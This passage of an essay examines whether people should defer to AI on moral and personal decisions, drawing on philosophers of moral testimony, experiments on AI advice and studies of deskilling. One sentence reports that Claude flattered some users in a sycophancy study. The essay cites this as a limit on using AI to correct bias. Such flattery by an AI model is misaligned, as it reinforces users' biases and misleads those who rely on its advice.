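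Alison Hills, the best-known critic of moral deference, thinks the explanation is that people need to understand why something is right or wrong, not just know that it is. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend and believes his or her answer that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Someone who understands a verdict can explain it to others and apply it to new cases. If Marta understood why the danger outweighed her promise, she could work out what to do when a colleague asks her to keep quiet about his drinking before shifts, instead of having to ask again.

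Hills also cares about acting for the right reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes a common view that an action based on "you told me so" lacks some of its moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. In an extreme case from Sliwa, Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save her. He does the right thing, but nobody would admire him for it.

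Sliwa replies that Sam is worrying because he doesn't see something obvious, and he would be just as worrying if he had worked it out by himself after ten minutes on the shore instead of phoning. In a later paper, Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth when it comes from a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that it is right, even if that knowledge comes from testimony. Marta could meet that standard. Hills could answer that wanting to do whatever is right is a less admirable motive than wanting to protect the people her neighbour might run over. That seems true, but it concerns how much credit Marta deserves, which matters very little to those people.

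In 2021, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an objection specific to machines. He argued that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it, and a machine has no such life. A friend who advises Marta to break her promise may have broken a similar promise and lived with the result, and she can be sorry if Marta's decision turns out badly.

Sparrow's point applies most clearly when Marta takes the verdict on trust. If the system reminds her that the neighbour drives his grandchildren to school, she can see why that matters, regardless of the source. But if she has only the recommendation, she has nobody to share the responsibility with. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) tentatively suggests that someone who receives false moral testimony always has other evidence against it, so the testimony doesn't justify the false belief. A doctor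 who relied on a mislabelled bottle would have an excuse, but on this view Marta could not shift the blame in the same way if telling the children was wrong.

### When deferring may be a duty

Sliwa points out that people defer to others about morality all the time when they ask for advice, though examples like Sam's make it look bizarre. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more than the bride's. A journalist leaving for a conflict zone wonders whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each asks someone whose judgement they trust, which seems sensible. They may know exactly how everyone will react and still be unsure what is fair, honest or cruel.

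Sliwa gives two reasons why another person may judge better. The first is bias. The couple will save money if they decide that asking his parents is fair, and they can't easily correct for this, since people who try to allow for their own bias may overdo it. The second is skill. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at spotting unfairness, which Sliwa compares to a radiologist's practice at telling a tumour from a harmless white blotch on an X-ray.

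Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further, arguing that people sometimes have a duty to defer. His premise is that people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Suppose Marta has often disagreed with her friend Daniel about questions like this one, and has usually concluded later that he was right. She estimates that she gets seven in ten right and he gets nine. If she follows her own view, she will act wrongly in about three cases out of ten, and if she follows his, in about one.

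Most of Marta's extra mistakes would harm other people. If she wrongly keeps quiet, her neighbour may hit a cyclist. If she wrongly speaks, he loses a friend he could confide in, and perhaps his car. By insisting on her own judgement, she would expose both the neighbour and the cyclist to a greater risk of being wronged, and she would have to justify that to them with more than a liking for making up her own mind.

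The argument for deferring is stronger for Marta's decision than for Clara's choice of a husband. Raz's independence condition protects decisions through which people shape their own lives, and Marta's decision is mainly about what she owes to others. The usual reason for deciding for oneself therefore counts for less, even though moral deference seems odder than deference about jobs or marriages.

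In *Moral Deference*, Enoch also tries to explain why deferring still feels wrong. He connects the feeling with the emotions that usually go with moral judgement. A decent person is moved by the particular things that make an act wrong, such as the danger to a cyclist, and not only by the abstract thought that it is wrong. Someone who defers may have only the abstract thought. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about basing moral views on any evidence that doesn't show the reasons, whether or not it comes from another person. If he is right, following an unexplained recommendation from an AI may feel wrong even when Marta has a duty to follow it.

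Critics of moral deference can accept much of this. Hills concedes that a person probably sometimes has most reason to defer. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, notes that it may be better to reach a moral truth by oneself, but that it may still be right to defer when the alternative is a serious risk of acting wrongly.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, distinguishes forming a belief on someone's word from continuing to hold it for that reason alone. A person who learns about the mating habits of arctic foxes from a friend can still cite the friend as her reason 20 years later. But it is disappointing if, after 20 years, she believes that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong only because her friend said so. Knutzen concludes that there is a standing presumption against moral deference, which considerations such as urgency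 or more important demands on a person's time can override. Marta could follow Daniel's advice this week, before anyone gets hurt, and think the question through afterwards.

Knutzen observes that the most convincing examples of justified deference are single occasions. Marta would probably defer to her friend Daniel only occasionally, because he is sometimes busy and would tire of settling her every dilemma. A chatbot is always available, so she could have a good reason to defer each time she asked it and still never work out a moral question for herself.

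### A judge without an answer key

Enoch's argument doesn't depend on the better judge being human. If Marta knew that an AI system was right about nine in ten of these questions, the argument would apply to it just as it does to Daniel. But it's hard to see how she could know this. A clinic can check many of a program's diagnoses against later tests, but nobody has a list of correct answers to questions like Marta's, and people disagree most about the hard ones, where she wants help. Some philosophers, whom Knutzen mentions only briefly, think difficulties of this kind explain why moral deference seems odd.

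Researchers have substitutes for an answer key, but each has a weakness. They could test a system on easy questions, such as whether to save a drowning child, but it might pass and still go badly wrong on hard ones. They could also ask people to rate its advice. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to the raters, who may share the same mistakes. Marta's evidence about Daniel was that she later came to agree with him. Coming to agree with the AI would be weaker evidence if the AI was good at persuading people of whatever it recommended. Daniel may be persuasive too, but Marta can also see how he treats people when he has to choose for himself.

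Marta can still apply Enoch's argument if she allows for her doubts. Suppose she thinks the system is either a good moral judge, right 90 per cent of the time, or no better than tossing a coin. If *p* is her confidence that it is a good judge, she should expect it to be right with probability

0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

This is higher than her own 70 per cent only if *p* is more than one half. If she fears instead that the system has picked up a mistaken value and gets only 30 per cent of the hard questions right, *p* has to be more than two-thirds. In the clinic, the staff could use records of past cases to work out how confident to be. Marta has to assess the system's moral judgement partly by using her own, even though she is consulting the system because she doubts her own.

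Clinics can measure how reliable a machine is at diagnosis, so assuming that it is known to be reliable exaggerates what they can already find out. With hard moral questions, much of the problem is finding out whether the machine is reliable, and the same assumption skips that step. Someone who rejects moral deference to AI in practice may therefore agree with Enoch about what Marta should do if she knew how reliable the AI was.

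Marta dreads a quarrel with her neighbour, which gives her a motive for deciding that she should keep quiet. Even if she can't check the system's moral answers, she can know that it doesn't share this motive. Sliwa's point about bias is therefore a reason to consult a machine even for someone who doesn't credit it with any moral wisdom. But this holds only if the machine hasn't picked up her bias from her. A chatbot that flatters her, as Claude flattered some users in Sharma and colleagues' study, won't reduce her bias.

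### Advisers that command and advisers that ask

Philosophers proposed artificial moral advisers before chatbots made them easy to build. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, sort the proposals by how much of the thinking they leave to the user. At one extreme, James Gips suggested in 1995 that machines might reason about ethics better than people because they are tireless, impartial and consistent, and that people should let machines guide their decisions. Eric Dietrich argued that morally superior machines should eventually replace us.

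In 2015, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an AI adviser that works from the user's own values, and Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed another version in 2018. Users rank their values in the first version and choose a moral framework in the second. The system then recommends actions that fit. It also monitors users and their surroundings, and warns them of anything likely to impair their judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts build in limits so that nobody could set up the adviser to recommend something monstrous.

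This design avoids part of the answer-key problem, because Marta can check whether a recommendation follows from the values she entered. But if she has ranked loyalty too high, the adviser's recommendations will consistently give it too much weight. The adviser also can't help her much if she doesn't know how to rank a promise against a stranger's safety. The experts' limits rule out only the worst advice, and somebody still has to choose the experts.

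Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call all these systems "authority machines", because users are supposed to take the advice at face value. They prefer "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds. In their example, two people are deciding whether to go for a walk, and one can either tell the other that it is raining or point to the window so that she sees for herself. In the preprint of their paper, they note that the second way of learning works even if the speaker is unreliable. A colleague who always jokes that a biologist has botched her statistics may prompt her to think back over her draft and find a real mistake. An AI could similarly lead someone to a moral insight without being a moral expert, since that person would be relying on their own judgement of what it pointed out.

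Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour the Socratic adviser that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, which asks users for their reasons, points out contradictions and unclear terms, and supplies relevant facts. They also endorse iSAGE, a language model proposed by Giubilini and colleagues. It would be trained on a person's past decisions and stated views, and would show her how her values have changed and whether her choices fit them. Both resemble the tutor that Koralus recommends for personal decisions.

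Their main argument against authority machines is that if the machine stopped working, users would be morally no better than before they used it. They define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, so a machine that got everyone to do the right thing without changing their motives would not count. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to build a moral tutor, but it doesn't answer Enoch, who is concerned about the people who suffer from moral mistakes. If Marta's neighbour is about to drive his grandchildren to school, a Socratic adviser that helps her grow as a person but leaves her with the wrong answer does not protect the children. An adviser could also ask questions and still give an answer. Following Knutzen's distinction, it could give its recommendation when time is short and come back to the reasons later.

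The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* uses Adam Smith's moral philosophy to make a similar case against authority machines. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it, and that they learn to do this through practice with family, friends and strangers. People who ask a chatbot what the spectator would think skip that practice. In the essay's example, a parent uses AI to explain to young children why the sea is salty, but insists on fumbling through an answer to "Why can't I take my friend's toy if he has two?" because parent and child both learn from the attempt. The essay gives no evidence that people who ask AI such questions become worse at answering them. Its example is also about teaching a child, when no one needs a quick answer to protect someone else. An adult with an urgent decision may have to leave the practice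 for another time.

### How people respond to moral advice from AI

People say they don't much want moral advice from machines. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four experiments by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted advisers of either kind less if they reasoned in a utilitarian way, judging actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare. This applied both to advisers who would harm one person for the greater good and to those who put the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. Participants expected AI to be more utilitarian than people. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human.

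People's stated opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to how much its advice influences them. In three experiments, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*) gave British participants everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

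In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told that the author had a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

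The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record affected how people responded to its advice. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a system called AdviceAI, then saw its advice on the dilemma and answered again. For half of them, the researchers had set the system to give useless advice during the trial. One participant with lazy teammates got advice to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower, but its record had no significant effect on how they responded to the final advice, which was sensible in both groups. After selfish advice, answers became about 18 points more selfish whether the system's earlier advice had been helpful or absurd.

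In the third experiment, 663 people received selfish advice from a system that had so far been helpful. One group got plausible reasons, another got the bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma, and a third got ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200. The bare recommendation made answers about 7 points more selfish, an effect not significantly different from that of advice with plausible reasons. The ridiculous reasons made answers about 7 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if it does, follow it because the AI recommended it.

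The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A summary of the laptop dilemma mentions the extra $100, so participants may have reconsidered the obvious reason for selling online without the AI spelling it out. On average, plausible reasons also seemed to move people about three points more than the bare recommendation did, a difference the experiment may have been too small to detect reliably. The researchers had not predicted the backfire effect and advise caution about it. In support of the researchers, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one person to save others made it no more persuasive.

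Landes and colleagues describe deference as the irresponsible way to take moral advice. That judgement comes from Hills, Howell and other philosophers, and the experiments could not have supported it because they did not measure whether participants ended up with better answers. A person who moved toward keeping the promise to the uncle may have deferred and been right. Myers and Everett's results also don't show whether utilitarian advice is correct, since an adviser can be unpopular for asking people to give up something they ought to give up.

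The findings bear on whether Enoch's argument is safe to act on. He asks people to follow the more reliable judge, which helps only if they can tell which one that is and let this guide them. In the second experiment, participants could tell that one version of AdviceAI gave terrible advice, and said they were less willing to follow it, but their answers moved as though its record didn't matter. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the final advice was sensible, so people might be more careful with a real promise. If they aren't, a duty to defer to good moral advisers will lead many of them to defer to bad ones whose advice merely sounds reasonable.

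## Skill, achievement and a good life

People who hand over a kind of decision get less practice at making it. The clinic's doctor may get worse at choosing drugs, and Marta at judging what a promise requires. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling, and it is one of the most common worries about AI. But if the machine stays reliable, it isn't obvious why the loss should matter, since few patients mind that their doctor couldn't make penicillin.

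The doctor might still need her skill at prescribing in case the program breaks down, or for other work, such as checking the program or teaching students. Using the skill might also be part of living well, so that she would be worse off if she stopped, even if her patients were not. A backup program would deal with breakdowns, and a better one might take over the checking and teaching. But no improvement in the program could give her a good that consists in doing the work herself, so only the argument about living well is an objection in principle to relying on a reliable machine.

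### A doctor in reserve

An example with invented figures shows how much the risk of a breakdown weakens the case for delegation. Suppose the doctor prescribes whenever the program is down. With regular practice she picks the best drug in 80 cases out of 100, but after years of leaving the choice to the program she picks it in only 70. The program picks it in 90. The clinic then does better by delegating than by having a well-practised doctor make every decision, as long as the program is down less than half the time.

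She might stay in practice by deciding one case in twenty herself. While the program is running, this causes about one extra poor prescription in every 200 cases. It prevents as many poor prescriptions as it causes only if the program is down about 5 per cent of the time or more. She could also practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would harm nobody.

These averages leave out a long failure that affects every clinic at once. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, observes that societies have historically recovered from technological change by forming new skills, so a society that had stopped forming them would struggle to recover. That is a good reason to keep training some doctors, but not for the clinic to do without its program on ordinary days.

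### What happens to unaided skill

How much skill people lose is hard to measure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines people as deskilled if, once an algorithm's help is removed, they make worse decisions than they would have if they had never received it. Nobody can observe how the same people would have decided without ever having the help, so researchers have to estimate this from a control group or from those people's earlier performance.

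The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that at the end of 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths, which they then used on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

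The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists critics' published objections, including that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. The study's own figures also show that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations on days with AI, which is below the rate they had reached earlier without it. That difference could be chance. But if the doctors had lost only the skill that the system supplies, the system should have made up for much of the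 loss. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres:

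| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Having AI available may make doctors less attentive for a time without destroying their skill.

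The Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The data also don't rule out a drop of up to about five percentage points in their rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which teams would receive an AI tool in random order and researchers would regularly remove it to see how well each team managed without it.

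In a randomised experiment on learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper gives 17), and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, against one for those with it, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix their errors.

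Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all the code, finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and since the programmers chose how to use the assistant, those keener to learn may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and nobody needed to know the library afterwards.

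Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar effect with fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In their second experiment, people solved 11 problems either alone or with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had started with the assistant solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. The gap was wider in the first experiment, at 57 against 74 per cent, but the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems in that experiment, and the assistant would have helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

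As with the programmers, people who had asked for answers did worse than people who had asked for hints, scoring 65 per cent compared with 76 per cent. But those who had the assistant and said they never used it scored 89 per cent, well above the control group, which had no assistant. This suggests that different kinds of people chose to use it in different ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, likewise found that how well people later performed without help was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than with how often they had asked for help.

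A worse score minutes after losing access to an AI assistant might reflect annoyance as much as lost ability. Longer studies could rule this out, but they are harder to randomise. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils. They estimate that pupils who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams.

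The evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill is thus stronger than the evidence that it takes skills away from experts. A profession could still lose a skill if its experts retire and newcomers never learn it. But AI may not have this effect on every beginner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better than those who had learned without it, though they studied only six doctors.

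### Skills worth dropping, and moral skill

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected to the invention of writing because he thought people would stop using their memories. He may have been right, but few people would give up writing to get better memories back. People have often dropped skills for better ones. A doctor who no longer has to remember how hundreds of drugs interact could use the time to learn how to talk to frightened patients. If she does, her life doesn't seem worse for the change.

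The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks some skills are harder to replace. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) extends the idea of deskilling from studies of factory work, where machines had made craftsmen's knowledge unnecessary, to moral skill. Like Aristotle, Vallor thinks people become good by practice. They learn to notice what someone needs, or to tell tact from dishonesty, by dealing with many real situations and seeing how they turn out. Such skill isn't enough for virtue, since a person may know how to be kind and not bother, but nobody can be reliably kind or just without it. A technology that removes the occasions for practice may therefore keep people from becoming good. Her examples include weapons that choose their own targets and robots that care for the old and sick. A nurse learns patience partly by looking after difficult patients, and she loses that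 practice if a robot looks after them. Vallor also thinks well-designed technology could improve people's moral skills.

Asking an AI about one promise would hardly affect Marta's moral skill, because she makes dozens of smaller judgements every week. An earpiece that told her what to say to everyone she met could weaken it. If a friend burst into tears while the earpiece was charging, she might not know what to do, but this is the problem of breakdowns again, and a second earpiece would solve it. But if being perceptive and kind is itself part of a good life, as Aristotle thought, Marta would lose something even if the earpiece never failed and her friends were always well treated. We can't learn from the experiments with polyps and fractions how likely this loss of skill is, since they didn't test anyone's moral perception, or whether Aristotle was right about a good life.

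### Clara's life by four standards

Suppose Clara, who asked a system whether to marry and which job to take, goes on to let it make every major choice until she is sixty. The system chooses well. She loves her husband, likes her work as a nurse, and has enough money. Whether she has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and philosophers have four main theories about that.

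Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering, and that the source of the pleasure doesn't matter in itself. On this view, Clara was right to follow the system's choices if they gave her more pleasure over her lifetime than her own would have, after counting both the enjoyment she missed by not choosing and the worry she avoided.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against hedonism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined scientists who could put someone in a tank and stimulate her brain to give her any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While there, she would believe it was all happening. Nozick thought people have three reasons to refuse. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating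 in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Clara's life is unlike life in Nozick's experience machine because her husband exists and loves her, and her patients really recover. She also does a great deal herself. The system only picked her job, and she still has to do the work, whether bravely and kindly or not. Most of Nozick's reasons for staying out of the machine therefore don't apply to a life like hers. Someone can reject hedonism because of the experience machine and still think that Clara has everything that matters.

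Nozick then imagined a device closer to Clara's system, a "result machine" that produces in the real world whatever a person would have produced. He found this disturbing too, because the machine would be living people's lives for them. Clara still lives her own life and her system makes only the major choices, so the worry applies to her in part. But Nozick gives little argument for it beyond suggesting that people want to live their lives themselves, and people who would welcome a result machine may not want that.

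The reluctance could also come from attachment to the familiar. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half chose to stay. People who had grown up with a result machine might be just as reluctant to give it up.

On the theory that a life goes well if the person gets what she wants, whether Clara should let the system decide depends on her desires. If she just wants a happy marriage and interesting work, the system is more likely to get them for her than she is. But if she also wants to be the one who chooses her husband, the system can't satisfy that desire by choosing for her, even if it picks the man she would have picked. So two people could follow the same advice and have equally pleasant lives, but one would be missing something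 she wanted if only she had wanted to choose for herself. If Clara is content to leave the choice to the system, a desire theorist can only ask whether she still would be if she were better informed, because he can't tell her that she ought to want to choose.

Other philosophers list goods that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. A typical list includes friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Clara may have had more friendship than if she had chosen alone, since the system was good at judging whom she would get on with. She has had less autonomy, if autonomy requires her to make her own decisions. Anyone who accepts such a list can therefore say that Clara has lost something even though she is content. To say that her life has gone worse overall, they would also need a way to weigh the lost autonomy against any friendship she gained, which the lists don't provide.

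Perfectionists think that people live well by developing and exercising the abilities that are central to human nature, which is close to what Mill valued in individuality. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) counts practical reason among these abilities and gives special weight to far-reaching plans that unite many smaller aims. Clara has carried out such plans for decades but has formed none of them herself. Of the four theories, perfectionism gives her the strongest reason for regret, and that reason is no weaker if the system chose well.

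If someone lets an AI make decisions for her, a perfectionist still has to consider what she does instead. If she learns the cello in the hours she would have spent agonising over jobs, she develops other abilities. She can also use her practical reason to run a theatre company, provided she doesn't let the AI run that too. Perfectionism gives her a reason to make some large and complicated decisions herself, but it doesn't obviously require that they be about her marriage or career.

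### Who achieved what

Achievement appears on many lists of objective goods, and Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a detailed account of what it is. For Bradford, an achievement has a process and a product. The process must be difficult, meaning it takes enough intense effort. The person must also cause the product competently, which means having enough justified true beliefs about how her activity brings it about. Someone who discovers a drug by accidentally knocking over a flask has not achieved the discovery in this sense, even if she worked hard. On Bradford's perfectionist account, achievements are valuable because effort exercises the will and competent causation exercises reason. The product can be worth very little. For example, climbing a mountain may be a great achievement even though being at the top is of no use to anyone.

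By this standard, the four programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had the assistant write everything achieved very little. They produced working code without much effort or much idea of why it worked. Those who asked about concepts and fixed their own errors worked harder and understood more of what they had done, so they came closer to meeting both conditions. A person can therefore achieve something with AI help if she still has something hard to do and understands how her work leads to the result. Clara's choice of a husband was not an achievement, because following a recommendation is easy and she couldn't explain why this one was good. But keeping the marriage happy for thirty years may well have been one.

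In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm start from Matthias's claim that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a learning machine does harm. They argue that there is a similar gap in credit when a machine takes over the hard part of a job and things go well. If the clinic's program picks a drug and the patient recovers, the doctor who typed in the test results can take little credit. She contributed less than she used to, and with less effort, although the outcome is better. Danaher and Nyholm think achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, so they regard this as a loss to workers and discuss policies that might make up for it.

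The clinic's patients could fairly reply that they came to get better, not to give the doctor something to achieve. If she keeps prescribing for the sake of her own achievement, ten in every hundred of them will miss out on the best drug. The clinic may owe her help finding other demanding work, but it can't ask sick people to accept worse treatment so that she can feel accomplished. The value of achievement is a better reason to keep a decision when mistakes would mainly harm the person making it.

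### Help from a superior mind

Help can make a person's own efforts pointless or leave them as important as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated this distinction in *Free to Optimize* (2009). In his example, a very powerful AI acts to ensure that a woman has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her the other $250. She seems to have earned nearly all of the money herself, but if she had planned to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the whole million, so she would have had the same amount without working.

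With this AI, she ends up with $1,000,000 whenever she earns less than that, so her work makes no difference to the total in that range. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does and then leaves her alone, so she ends up with $1,000,000 plus her earnings. It gives her 4,000 times as much as the first AI did, yet every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. On this view, what matters is how far the outcome depends on what she does, not how much help she gets.

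Another danger, according to Yudkowsky, is that people will believe help is so reliable that they stop trying, as some heirs to large fortunes do. He doesn't think the helper should solve this by pretending to be less reliable. People want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

Clara's system doesn't make her choices pointless in this way. If she had ignored its advice and married someone unsuitable, the system wouldn't have stopped her, and she would have had an unhappy marriage. The outcome still depended on her, though mostly on her one decision to keep following the advice. If a system had secretly arranged for all her options to turn out equally well, the outcome wouldn't have depended on her at all, and she might have enjoyed choosing among them without ever suspecting this.

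Yudkowsky suggests that a better kind of help would be a world with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to plan around. His model is the legal practice of following precedent, which lets people predict how courts will treat them and act accordingly. He presents this as a minimum that any better proposal would have to match. The drawback is that a helper that only improves the rules must let people make ruinous mistakes it could have prevented. He also says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI did it. His objection to too much help therefore applies where people care how they reach a result as well as whether they reach it, and not to the clinic's prescriptions. He leaves it to people to say where they care about this.

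Yudkowsky's essay "Amputation of Destiny", published a few days earlier, is about how living alongside a superior mind affects people. He complains that in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories the lion Aslan does everything important, which turns the children from main characters into hangers-on. He finds the same fault in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines called Minds run a peaceful, wealthy society while its human citizens enjoy themselves. He suggests that superintelligent beings should either stay out of the activities in which people compete or share their world with people whose emotions have changed so that they don't mind.

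But nearly everyone already lives among people who are cleverer and more important than they are, and most don't find their lives ruined by it. A gardener can be proud of her roses even if a botanist would have grown better ones. The essay is more convincing about humanity as a whole, which has never been overshadowed before. For one person, being a main character in history seems to matter less than having the outcome of her own life depend on what she does, and that could be true for the Culture's citizens.

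### Difficulty by choice

If machines do everything necessary, people can still choose to make things hard for themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but golfers agree to use clubs because otherwise there would be no golf. Suits thought that people in a utopia where every need was met would spend their time on games. Chess partly supports this, since people still play it even though computers have been able to beat the best players since the 1990s.

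Danaher takes up the idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that games can give people much of what they used to get from work, including mastery of a craft and the company of others who care about it. Bradford's account supports him, because a difficult game played with understanding is a real achievement even if nothing useful comes of it. On this view, someone who lets machines make her decisions has more time for pursuits she chooses and need not achieve any less.

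Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do practically anything better than people can. Many leisure activities would then lose their point too. There would be little reason to run for fitness if a pill worked just as well, or to practise the piano if a machine could implant the skill. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves goals that by definition require their own unaided effort. They could also get purposes from one another, as when a woman wants her brother, and not a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

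Suits doubted that games would be enough. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper describes a vision of utopia's downfall, in which people decide that lives spent playing games are hardly worth living. They delude themselves into thinking their work is needed, and believe, for example, that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Bradford could reply that a life spent on games may be full of achievement. But a doctor who wants her patients to need her can't satisfy that desire by playing golf, or by diagnosing old cases against the clock.

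Keeping the real decision wouldn't satisfy her wish to be needed either. If the program prescribes better than she does, her patients don't need her to prescribe, whether or not the clinic lets the program decide. By insisting on prescribing, she puts an unnecessary obstacle in the way of their treatment. That is uncomfortably close to Suits's definition of a game, except that golfers bear the difficulty of using clubs themselves, while her patients would bear the consequences of her prescribing. If she wants to be needed, she should look for work in which someone needs her.

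Clara is in a better position. If she turns down the system's advice and picks her own job, she accepts a somewhat lower chance of a good result so that she can make the choice herself. A golfer also accepts a lower chance of success for the sake of doing something a particular way. But Clara's difficulty is part of a decision that matters, and she would bear most of the consequences of a mistake. She doesn't need a game, which would be a poor substitute anyway. It might train her judgement just as well, but it wouldn't help her find out what she wants from her work, and nothing else in her life would depend on how she played.

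Clara's marriage also concerns the man she marries, and he may want her to have chosen him. A system might be better than Clara at predicting whether they will be happy, but if it chose him for her, he wouldn't have what he wanted, just as a better singer can't stand in for the bride's brother. Clara's deciding is part of the result they both want, whereas very few patients feel that way about who picked their drug. She therefore still has a reason to decide even if the system is more accurate, though its accuracy may give her a good reason to hear its prediction first.

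## Decisions about other people and the right to a human decision

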